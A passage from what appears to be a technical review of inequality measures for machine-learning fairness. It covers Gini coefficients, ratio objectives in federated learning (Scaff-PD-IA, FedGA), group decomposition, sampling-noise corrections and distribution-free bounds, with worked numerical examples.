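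Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a minimum standard, which they call a minimum rate constraint. Instead of requiring equal recall, a developer might require recall of at least 80% for every group and then maximise accuracy. This rule gives the developer no reason to harm a group already above 80%. For client losses, the equivalent is a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1.5, Model B would pass and Model A would fail. The developer has to justify the number, but the argument is then about how much loss is acceptable, as it should be.

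### Training against a ratio

Nakakita and colleagues train a model to have a low relative unfairness index, which is the mean loss of the worst-off clients (U) divided by the mean loss of the best-off clients (V). If each group is a fifth of the clients, U / V is the 20:20 ratio.

Ratios are unstable to optimise, so they replace the ratio with a difference,

U − φV,

where φ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At φ = 0 the method simply minimises the mean loss of the worst-off fifth. A larger φ gives more credit for a high loss among the best-off.

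The ratio and the difference are related by U / V = φ + (U − φV) / V. Nakakita and colleagues use this to bound the ratio from above and below, by replacing the last V with its smallest and largest possible values. If V varies a lot between models, the bounds are far apart, and the difference can rank models in the opposite order to the ratio.

For example, the difference is 1.8 − 0.8φ for Model A and 1.2 − 0.2φ for Model B, which is smaller for every φ below 1. A developer using this method would therefore always choose Model B, which is better for the worst-off clients. But Model B's 20:20 ratio is 6 and Model A's is 2.25, so a developer trying to minimise the ratio would choose Model A.

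The difference can reward levelling down in some cases. Unlike the Gini, it doesn't reward adding 1 to every loss, which raises it by 1 − φ. But if the losses of Model B's two favoured clients rise from 0.2 to 1.2, all ten clients have equal losses and none is better off. At φ = 0.2 the difference falls from 1.16 to 0.96, an apparent improvement, while the mean times (1 + Gini) correctly rises from 1.16 to 1.2.

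For training, Nakakita and colleagues write the difference as a min-max problem:

minimise over models the maximum over λ of Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ.

The weights λᵢ add up to 1 and are chosen to make the model's weighted loss as large as possible. With ten clients and φ = 0.2, each of the two worst-off clients gets a weight of 0.625, each of the two best-off gets −0.125, and the rest get zero. The result is the difference divided by 1 − φ, and this division doesn't change which model is best. The negative weights are new compared with earlier methods, and they cause training to push up the losses of the best-off clients.

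The algorithm, Scaff-PD-IA, looks for the solution in rounds:

1. Each client calculates its loss and its gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that loss fastest, and sends both to the server.
2. The server shifts the weights λ towards the clients with large losses and away from those with small ones, without moving too far from the previous weights.
3. The server combines the gradients using the new weights and sends the result to all clients.
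4. Each client takes several training steps on its own data. At each step it corrects its own gradient towards the combined one, so that it doesn't drift off towards a model that suits only itself.
5. The server combines the clients' changes, again using the weights λ, and updates the shared model.

Nakakita and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the solution, with a squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The proof requires every client's loss to be strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and it limits φ. If m and M are the smallest and largest curvatures of the losses, the condition in their theorem works out as φ < m / (m + M) for groups that don't overlap, a limit of at most one half. A stricter assumption in their appendix would keep φ below 0.2. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments,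 which used φ = 0.2.

They also give a formula for choosing φ, which is meant to balance the loss of the worst-off against the ratio. The formula approximately minimises U / √V. This criterion has the original fault, because adding 1 to every loss of Model B improves it from 2.68 to 2.01.

### What a larger φ does to the clients

The main theorem of Nakakita and colleagues is that raising φ cannot raise the ratio, provided that training finds the exact solution. The proof needs only two inequalities. Take two values, φ₁ < φ₂, let U₁ and V₁ be the two group means for the best model at φ₁, and let U₂ and V₂ be those for the best model at φ₂. Each model is at least as good as the other by its own objective, so

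U₁ − φ₁V₁ ≤ U₂ − φ₁V₂ and

U₂ − φ₂V₂ ≤ U₁ − φ₂V₁.

Adding the two lines cancels U₁ and U₂ and leaves (φ₂ − φ₁)V₁ ≤ (φ₂ − φ₁)V₂. Since φ₂ is larger than φ₁, V₁ ≤ V₂.

The second inequality is equivalent to U₂ ≤ U₁ + φ₂(V₂ − V₁). The worst-off group's mean is at least as large as the best-off group's, so U₁ / V₁ is at least 1 and therefore larger than φ₂. Replacing φ₂ with U₁ / V₁ can only make the right-hand side larger, and it simplifies to U₁V₂ / V₁. Dividing by V₂ gives the theorem, U₂ / V₂ ≤ U₁ / V₁.

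The same inequalities also show that a larger φ cannot lower the mean loss of either the worst-off or the best-off group. The first inequality can be rewritten as U₂ − U₁ ≥ φ₁(V₂ − V₁), and the right-hand side is never negative, so U₁ ≤ U₂. If the ratio falls, the best-off group's mean loss must have risen, because the numerator has not shrunk.

An example with two clients and one parameter θ shows how odd the result can be. The first client's loss is 1 + θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the second's is 0.2 + 0.2(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1.

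| | θ | First client's loss | Second client's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| φ = 0.5 | −0.11 | 1.012 | 0.447 | 2.27 |

At φ = 0.5 the method moves θ below 0, away from both clients' optima. Both losses rise, but the ratio improves because the second client's loss rises by a larger proportion. This is levelling down in the strict sense. With more than two clients, an improved ratio need not mean strict levelling down, since clients in the middle or individuals within the two groups may gain.

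### Why did accuracy improve?

The experiments seem to show the opposite. Scaff-PD is essentially Scaff-PD-IA with φ = 0, so comparing the two shows the effect of raising φ to 0.2. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose by almost three percentage points for the worst-off fifth and from 94.4% to 95.2% for the best-off fifth. On small colour photographs, it rose from 24.5% to 25.0% for the worst-off fifth and fell from 47.9% to 47.5% for the best-off fifth.

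The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns losses at the exact solution, while the experiments measure a neural network's accuracy on held-out images after a fixed number of rounds. The worst-off fifth of clients by accuracy may also differ from the worst-off fifth by loss. Nakakita and colleagues report the ratio of the two groups' losses but not the losses themselves, so readers can't check whether both rose.

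The gain on the digits may come from how the new weights change the course of training, or from chance. According to their own theory, it is unlikely to come from better generalisation to new images, because their bound on the difference between training and new data gets looser as the weights become more uneven. By their definition of unevenness, going from φ = 0 to φ = 0.2 with fifths makes the main term of the bound about 27% larger.

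So the experiments give some reason to try the method, but not to expect that it will generally help badly served clients. Anyone who uses it should report U and V as well as their ratio.

### FedGA: using the Gini as an alarm

In Liu's FedGA, the server uses the Gini coefficient only to decide when to start favouring weaker clients. A separate formula sets how strongly to favour them. FedGA does not minimise the coefficient itself.

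In every round, each participating client measures the shared model's accuracy on its own validation data and sends the result to the server, adding only four bytes to the message. The server calculates the Gini of these accuracies, using the older version of the formula that divides by n − 1. It compares the average Gini over the latest few rounds with the average over the same number of rounds before them. Early in training, the Gini usually falls quickly without intervention as the model learns the basics of the task. Once the decrease between the two averages is smaller than a set threshold, the server starts to intervene.

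From then on, the server weights each client's update according to the client's error rate. It divides that error rate by the sum of all clients' error rates, multiplies the result by a parameter λ (unrelated to the weights in Scaff-PD-IA), and makes the client's weight proportional to the exponential of this product. Liu proves that, unless all clients are equally accurate, the least accurate client gets more than an equal share of the weight and the most accurate client gets less.

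Suppose nine clients each have an error rate of 20% and a tenth has 70%, the same proportions as Model A's losses. Each of the nine accounts for 8% of the total error, and the tenth accounts for 28%. The tenth client then gets 12% of the weight at λ = 1, 23% at λ = 5 and 45% at λ = 10.

The formula is not replication invariant, a weakness that Liu doesn't discuss. If we replace each of the ten clients with ten copies, every share of the error falls to a tenth of what it was, and the exponentials move closer together. At λ = 5, the worst-off tenth of clients would get 11% of the weight instead of 23%. A value of λ that works for ten clients will have very little effect with a thousand.

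Liu compared FedGA with up to eight other methods, running each experiment five times. The table shows the results on one of the synthetic datasets for FedGA, FedAvg, the q-fair method and FedFV, which came closest to FedGA.

| | Mean accuracy | Accuracy of the worst-off tenth | Gini of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.5% | 0.0% | 0.325 |
| q-fair | 81.0% | 32.7% | 0.150 |
| FedFV | 83.5% | 39.6% | 0.128 |
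| FedGA | 84.0% | 43.1% | 0.120 |

Here the mean and the worst-off tenth both improved greatly compared with FedAvg, so the lower Gini is not a result of levelling down. FedGA's lead over FedFV is less certain, because their Ginis differ by 0.008 and each varied by about 0.02 between runs. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which Liu divided very unevenly among the clients, the worst-off tenth had an accuracy of 38.9% with FedGA, compared with 30.6% with FedAvg.

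Delaying the intervention seems to help, though not on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, FedGA had a Gini of 0.109 with the delay and 0.129 when it favoured weaker clients from the first round. The worst-off tenth of clients had an accuracy of 38.9% with the delay and 34.7% without it. On the synthetic data, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. More intervention isn't always better. When Liu raised λ from 1 to 10, the Gini on most datasets fell at first and then rose.

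One of Liu's tests shows why the Gini still has to be read alongside other figures, even in this limited role. The clients held photographs of objects from four sources, and the table gives the ResNet-18 network's accuracy on each source.

| | Amazon | Caltech | DSLR | Webcam | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention from the start | 68.8% | 58.8% | 64.4% | 77.6% | 0.075 |
| Delayed intervention | 70.5% | 58.4% | 68.8% | 75.3% | 0.067 |

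The delay lowered the Gini coefficient and raised the average accuracy. But the worst-off of the four clients, the one with the Caltech photographs, did not improve. The Gini fell because the two middle clients did better and the best-off client did worse.

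## Choosing the units and estimating from limited data

An inequality index is computed from a list of losses. Someone first has to decide whose losses to include, then estimate each one from a limited number of examples. Both steps can change the result as much as the choice of index does.

### Regions, hospitals and patients

Suppose Model A's ten clients are hospitals, five in the north of a country and five in the south, and the hospital with the loss of 2.8 is in the south. The mean loss is then 0.8 in the north and 1.2 in the south. Suppose also that every hospital has the same number of patients, and that at each hospital half the patients have a loss of 0.5 times the hospital's mean and the other half have a loss of 1.5 times the mean.

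| Unit | Losses | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Hospitals | nine of 0.8, one of 2.8 | 0.18 |
| Patients | 45% have 0.4, 45% have 1.2, 5% have 1.4, 5% have 4.2 | 0.35 |

The same model's losses are more than three times as unequal between patients as between regions, because each round of averaging removes some of the differences.

Coarse units can also make two models look alike. If both of Model B's favoured hospitals are in the north, its regional means are also 0.8 and 1.2, so a regional comparison can't distinguish it from Model A. If each region has one favoured hospital, both regional means are 1 and the Gini between regions is 0, although no hospital's loss has changed.

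The Gini also depends on how hospitals are weighted. Suppose Model A's worst-off hospital has 10 patients and the other nine have 1,000 each. If we weight hospitals by their number of patients, Model A's Gini falls from 0.18 to 0.003. Model B's rises from 0.16 to 0.18 if its two favoured hospitals are among the large ones, so Model B becomes the more unequal of the two. Equal weights make sense for a developer who owes each hospital a working product. If the developer cares more about how many people the model serves badly, weighting by patients is a better fit.

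### Splitting unfairness by group

Speicher and colleagues wanted a single index that covers both individuals and groups. They consider decisions with two outcomes, coded 1 for the desirable one, such as getting a loan, and 0 for the other. A person's benefit is the outcome the classifier assigns, minus the outcome the person deserves, plus 1. This gives the benefits of 0, 1 and 2 in their ten-person example. Other fairness aims need other definitions of benefit. If the aim is equal approval rates, for example, every approval counts as 1 and every refusal as 0.

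Their index, the generalised entropy of order 2, splits exactly into two parts:

GE = ½ [Σ (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)² − 1] + Σ (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)² GE_g.

The sums run over groups, and n_g, μ_g and GE_g are the size, mean benefit and index of group g. The first part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's mean. The second part adds up the inequality inside the groups.

In the example, the ten people belong to three groups.

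| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits in group 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Benefits in group 2 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 |
| Benefits in group 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| Group means | 1, 1.25, 0.75 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Inequality between groups | 0.025 | 0 |
| Inequality within groups | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For the first classifier, the between-group part is ½ × (0.2 × 1² + 0.4 × 1.25² + 0.4 × 0.75² − 1) = 0.025. Group 1 has no internal inequality, so it adds nothing. Group 2 has an index of 0.22 and a weight of 0.625, so it adds 0.1375. Group 3 has an index of 0.167 and a weight of 0.225, so it adds 0.0375. The total is 0.2.

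The second classifier treats the groups equally on average but is more unequal overall. Someone who compared only the group means would choose it.

Speicher and colleagues proved that this conflict is a general one. Take the classifier with the lowest total inequality at a required level of accuracy. If another classifier at that level has less inequality between groups, its total must still be higher, so its inequality within groups must have risen by more than the inequality between groups fell. (If several classifiers tie for the lowest total, the comparison is with the one that has the least inequality between groups.)

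They saw the effect in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, when predicting who would reoffend within two years. They used an existing training method that narrowed the gap in false negative rates between white and other defendants. As they tightened its constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality also rose over part of the range.

In the same data, total inequality for one classifier reached almost 0.6 at some decision thresholds, while inequality between groups defined by gender and race never exceeded about 0.01. Group differences may still matter. Each person's benefit depends on a single decision, so much of the inequality within groups may be chance. Even if everyone had the same risk of a wrong decision, only some people would get one. The between-group share also depends on how finely we divide the population. Splitting groups further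 never lowers inequality between groups, which equals the total when each person is a separate group.

The formula also accounts for group sizes, which Speicher and colleagues count as an advantage over a plain difference in rates. In their example, one group has 70% of the people who deserve a negative decision and the other has 30%. The inequality between groups is 0.06 if the false positive rates are 0.8 in the larger group and 0.6 in the smaller, and 0.04 if the rates are swapped.

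The group sizes have this effect only because they change the mean. The variance between the groups is 0.0084 in both cases, but the mean benefit is 0.26 in the first and 0.34 in the second. Applying the same index to the false positive rates instead of the benefits gives 0.008 and 0.010, which reverses the order.

### The Gini's remainder

The Gini does not split exactly into within-group and between-group parts when the groups' losses overlap. It averages the absolute gaps in loss between all pairs of clients, and pairs from the same group give the within-group part. For pairs from different groups, the average gap equals the gap between the group means only if no client in the group with the lower mean has a higher loss than a client in the other group. When the groups overlap, some gaps run the opposite way. These offset other gaps in the difference of means but not in the average of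 absolute gaps, so the Gini has a remainder that belongs to neither part.

With the worst-off hospital in the south, Model A has no such reversed pairs. Its Gini of 0.18 is the sum of 0.10 between regions and 0.08 within them. The within-region part weights each region's Gini by the region's share of the clients times its share of the loss. Model B, with one favoured hospital in each region, has a Gini of 0.16, made up of 0 between regions, 0.08 within them and a remainder of 0.08. This remainder, half of the Gini, comes from comparing hospitals across the border, even though the two regions have identical lists of losses.

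Even without a remainder, the index affects how much inequality we attribute to the groups. Region accounts for 56% of Model A's Gini but 11% of its generalised entropy (0.02 of 0.18).

### Do demographic gaps follow the Gini?

Reducing inequality across the whole population does not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups, so developers, who often lack demographic data, cannot rely on it to do so. Evening out losses within each region lowers the Gini without changing the regional gap. The gap can also change while the Gini stays the same, as happens when Model B's favoured hospitals are moved from one region to another.

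Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, examined whether population-level inequality and demographic group fairness change together in practice. They used Twitter accounts that other researchers had matched to US voter records, which gave them each user's gender, race, age and party. The data cover 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 174,600 users who tweeted every month.

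For each day, they calculated the Gini coefficient of the likes and retweets that authors received, and the share that went to the top 1% of authors. They compared these with two measures of the gaps between groups: the average distance of the group means from their overall average, and 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group mean to the highest.

On days with a higher Gini, the average gaps between groups also tended to be larger. The rank correlations were as high as 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for pairs such as race and gender. They were weaker for the gap between the highest and lowest groups, and there was no significant correlation for political affiliation alone.

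Ghosh and colleagues recommend inequality indices as a possible substitute when demographic data are missing, and stress that their results are only correlations. I would be more cautious. A single tweet with an enormous number of likes raises the day's Gini, the share of the top 1% and the mean of its author's group, even if the platform treats every group alike. The effect is larger in small groups, which might explain why pairs of attributes gave stronger correlations. The average distance between group means also grows when everyone gets more likes, because it is an absolute measure. The study did not include the experiment a developer would need, which is to change the platform to reduce inequality and then measure the gaps between groups.

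### Languages without test data

Some units on the list may have no results. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) measured how equally language models serve English and India's 22 officially recognised languages. Most of these 23 languages had no test data for most tasks. In the main results, languages without test data count as having zero performance. An appendix gives the Gini for the tested languages alone.

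The table shows results for one model, MuRIL, after training on English examples. The last column is the Gini a model would get if it did equally well on all the tested languages and the untested languages counted as zero.

| Task | Languages tested | Gini, tested languages | Gini, all 23 | Lowest possible, all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 10 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 6 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
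| Answering questions | 4 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The Gini for all 23 languages depends almost entirely on how many of them lack test sets, so no model could have lowered it much. Khanuja and colleagues, however, conclude from its small variation between models that no model had addressed the disparity. When they trained MuRIL on Hindi instead of English, its Gini for part-of-speech tagging fell from 0.09 to 0.03 among the tested languages, but only from 0.76 to 0.75 among all 23.

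Scoring an untested language as zero can understate how well a model works in it. MuRIL's training text included 16 Indian languages, and it may work reasonably well in several that have no test set. The zeros have some justification, though, since a language that nobody tests probably gets little attention from developers.

The Gini gives Bodo, with 1.6 million speakers, the same weight as Hindi, with 692 million, although Khanuja and colleagues weight languages by speakers when they average performance. English, Hindi and Urdu, the three languages with test data for the last task, account for 56% of the speakers in their list, so weighting by speakers would cut the lowest possible Gini for that task from 0.87 to 0.44.

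Reporting a range would be a more honest way to handle missing results. *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data* (Banks, Glinnan and Komarova, 2025) shows how to find the lowest and highest values of an index, including the Gini and the Palma ratio, when we know only an interval for each value. In a survey of older people in England, many respondents gave only a range for their savings, so the Gini could be anything from 0.714 to 0.792. Several standard ways of filling in the missing amounts gave estimates that spanned only about a third of that range, which made them look more precise than the data allowed.

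If we apply this approach to the last task in the table and let each untested language score anywhere from zero to perfect, the Gini could be anything from nearly 0 to 0.88. We could narrow this range only by testing other languages, not by adding test examples in English, Hindi and Urdu.

### Why noise looks like inequality

Even a client with test data may have only a few dozen examples, so its measured loss will differ from its true loss by chance. These errors raise an inequality index instead of cancelling out, because they spread the measured losses further apart than the true ones.

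One of the simulations by Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, makes a good example. There are 100 groups of 50 people, and the model's true accuracy is 80% for every group, so the true inequality is zero. The variance of a group's measured error rate is 0.2 × 0.8 / 50 = 0.0032, which is a standard deviation of 0.057. About two-thirds of the groups will therefore have measured error rates between 14% and 26%. For a roughly bell-shaped spread, the Gini is the standard deviation divided by √π times the mean:

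0.057 / (1.77 × 0.2) = 0.16.

This equals Model B's Gini but comes from chance alone. The 20:20 ratio of the measured error rates would be about 2.3, close to Model A's 2.25.

The false inequality shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. The expected results below assume many groups, each with a true error rate of 20%.

| Examples per group | Gini of measured error rates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
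| 10 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.05 |

The Gini produced by sampling noise also depends on the model's accuracy. With 50 examples per group and a true error rate of 5% in every group, the Gini would be about 0.34, so the more accurate model would look twice as unequal as the one with a 20% error rate.

Lum and colleagues simulated six measures of differences between groups, including generalised entropy and the gap between the highest and lowest groups, and all six were too high on average. The error grew when they divided the same 5,000 people into more groups. A developer who compares the differences among 15 age groups with those among 40 languages may therefore conclude that language matters more, even if the true differences are the same size. Leaving out small groups would reduce the noise but would also exclude people who may already be badly served.

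This problem affects current work on language models. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) proposes a method for training models to reason and compares it with GRPO, a common alternative, using the Gini of success rates across problems. It estimates each success rate from 16 attempts. If every problem had a true success rate of 50%, 16 attempts would still give a Gini of about 0.14. The new method had the lower Gini in every comparison, and since both methods had the same number of attempts, noise alone does not obviously explain the difference. But the reported Ginis will be too high, and a higher average success rate would by itself tend to lower a method's Gini.

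### Correcting for noise

The error is easy to calculate for the variance, because the expected variance of the measured accuracies equals the variance of the true accuracies plus the average sampling variance. Lum and colleagues therefore estimate each group's sampling variance as Y(1 − Y)/n, where Y is its measured accuracy and n its number of examples, and subtract the average from the measured variance. They set any negative result to zero. In the example with 100 equal groups, the correction subtracts about 0.0032, which is all of the apparent variance.

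The corrected estimate still needs a margin of error, but the usual bootstrap gives an inaccurate one. A bootstrap draws new samples at random from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate for each. Every new sample contains noise from both the original data and the new draw, so its sampling variance is almost twice as large. Lum and colleagues subtracted the variance from both sources, then counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations with groups of equal size.

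| True accuracies | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| From 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They also tested a classifier that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without a correction, its true positive rate (the share of high earners it identifies) seemed to differ significantly by race and by age. With the double correction, the data were compatible with no difference. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

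The formula subtracts nothing for a group with one member, where the noise is greatest, because Y is then either 0 or 1 and Y(1 − Y) is zero. It also corrects only the variance, but dividing the corrected variance by twice the squared mean gives a corrected generalised entropy of order 2. For average losses instead of accuracies, a developer can estimate a client's sampling variance as the variance of the losses on its examples divided by the number of examples. The Gini and the 20:20 ratio have no equally simple correction. Simulating the index with equal true losses and the actual numbers of examples, as in the calculation above, shows how much of the measured value chance would produce.

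With only a few clients, the Gini coefficient has a lower maximum, and the fifths compared by the 20:20 ratio may not contain a whole number of clients.

### Bounding an index from a sample

The clients or users in a test may be a sample from a much larger population. Deng and colleagues developed a method for calculating an upper limit on the population's Gini or Atkinson measure from such a sample, without assuming anything about the shape of the loss distribution. The method treats each sampled loss as exact, so it accounts for uncertainty about who was sampled but not for noise in each client's average loss.

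The distribution function F(x) is the fraction of the population whose loss is at most x. If losses vary continuously and we sort a sample of n of them, the fraction of the population below the i-th smallest behaves like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of losses. We can therefore calculate in advance how far F is likely to be from the sample's distribution function, and draw curves below and above the sample's function that probably contain F between them.

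Turning these curves on their side gives limits for the loss at every rank p, which we can call x(p). The Gini can be written as

G = ∫ 2p x(p) dp / ∫ x(p) dp − 1,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The numerator is the mean loss times (1 + Gini), and the denominator is the mean loss. Deng and colleagues put the highest possible losses into the numerator and the lowest possible ones into the denominator, so the result can't be below the true Gini if F lies between the two curves.

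The resulting bound is loose, because no population can have the highest and the lowest losses at the same time. Suppose we knew each of Model A's losses to within 10%. The numerator would be at most 1.18 × 1.1 = 1.298 and the denominator at least 0.9, so the bound would be 0.44. If we instead search for the most unequal list of losses that fits the intervals, as Banks and colleagues do, the maximum is 0.24.

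The guarantee for the Atkinson measure uses the lowest possible losses for the power mean and the highest for the ordinary mean. It is stated for 0 ≤ ε < 1. Extending it to ε ≥ 1 would be of little use, because a sample can't rule out that a few people outside it have zero loss, which would put the measure at its maximum. The losses also need a known upper limit, since otherwise someone outside the sample might have an enormous loss.

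The stated confidence level also seems to be wrong. Deng and colleagues construct the upper curve by mirroring the lower one, and prove that each holds with probability 1 − δ. They then assume that both hold together with the same probability, but the two curves can fail on different samples. With a sample of one and δ = 5%, the lower curve fails if the sampled loss is among the lowest 5% in the population and the upper curve fails if it is among the highest 5%, so at least one curve fails 10% of the time. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the Gini can construct each curve at 97.5%.

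In one experiment, a model listed which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image might have received. Deng and colleagues used 2,500 images to compare 50 thresholds for including a treatment on the list. They chose the threshold with the lowest bound on the mean loss plus 0.2 times the Gini. This gave more equal losses than the threshold with the lowest bound on the mean alone. The unit here is an image, so the inequality isn't unfair to anyone, but the experiment shows that the bounds are tight enough to affect the choice of threshold.

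The combined objective can reward levelling down. In a large sample with a mean loss below 0.2, raising the lowest loss improves the score because the Gini term falls by more than the mean rises. Multiplying the mean by (1 + Gini) avoids this.

In the other experiment, a film recommender suggested a set of films to each user, and each user's loss reflected both unsuitable suggestions and suitable films that the recommender missed. Deng and colleagues used 2,000 samples to calculate bounds on the Atkinson measure at ε = 0.5 for two versions of the recommender. The version with the lower bound had more equal losses, including within age and gender subgroups that the method had not used.

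Members of the same team later applied the bounds to prompts, the instructions that developers give language models, in *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023). A developer chooses a measure, such as the Gini, and the highest acceptable value. The method tests a list of candidate prompts and keeps those whose upper bound is below that value. The developer can then pick the most helpful of the prompts that meet this condition. Before calculating the measure, Zollo and colleagues convert every score for which higher is better into a loss. This avoids mixing such scores with ones for which lower is better, which can distort a combined ranking.

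These guarantees require the test sample to come from the population that will use the model, although Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to populations that differ from the sample. Without such an extension, a developer who tests a chatbot mainly on English speakers can't use the result to bound the inequality in its losses among everyone else.
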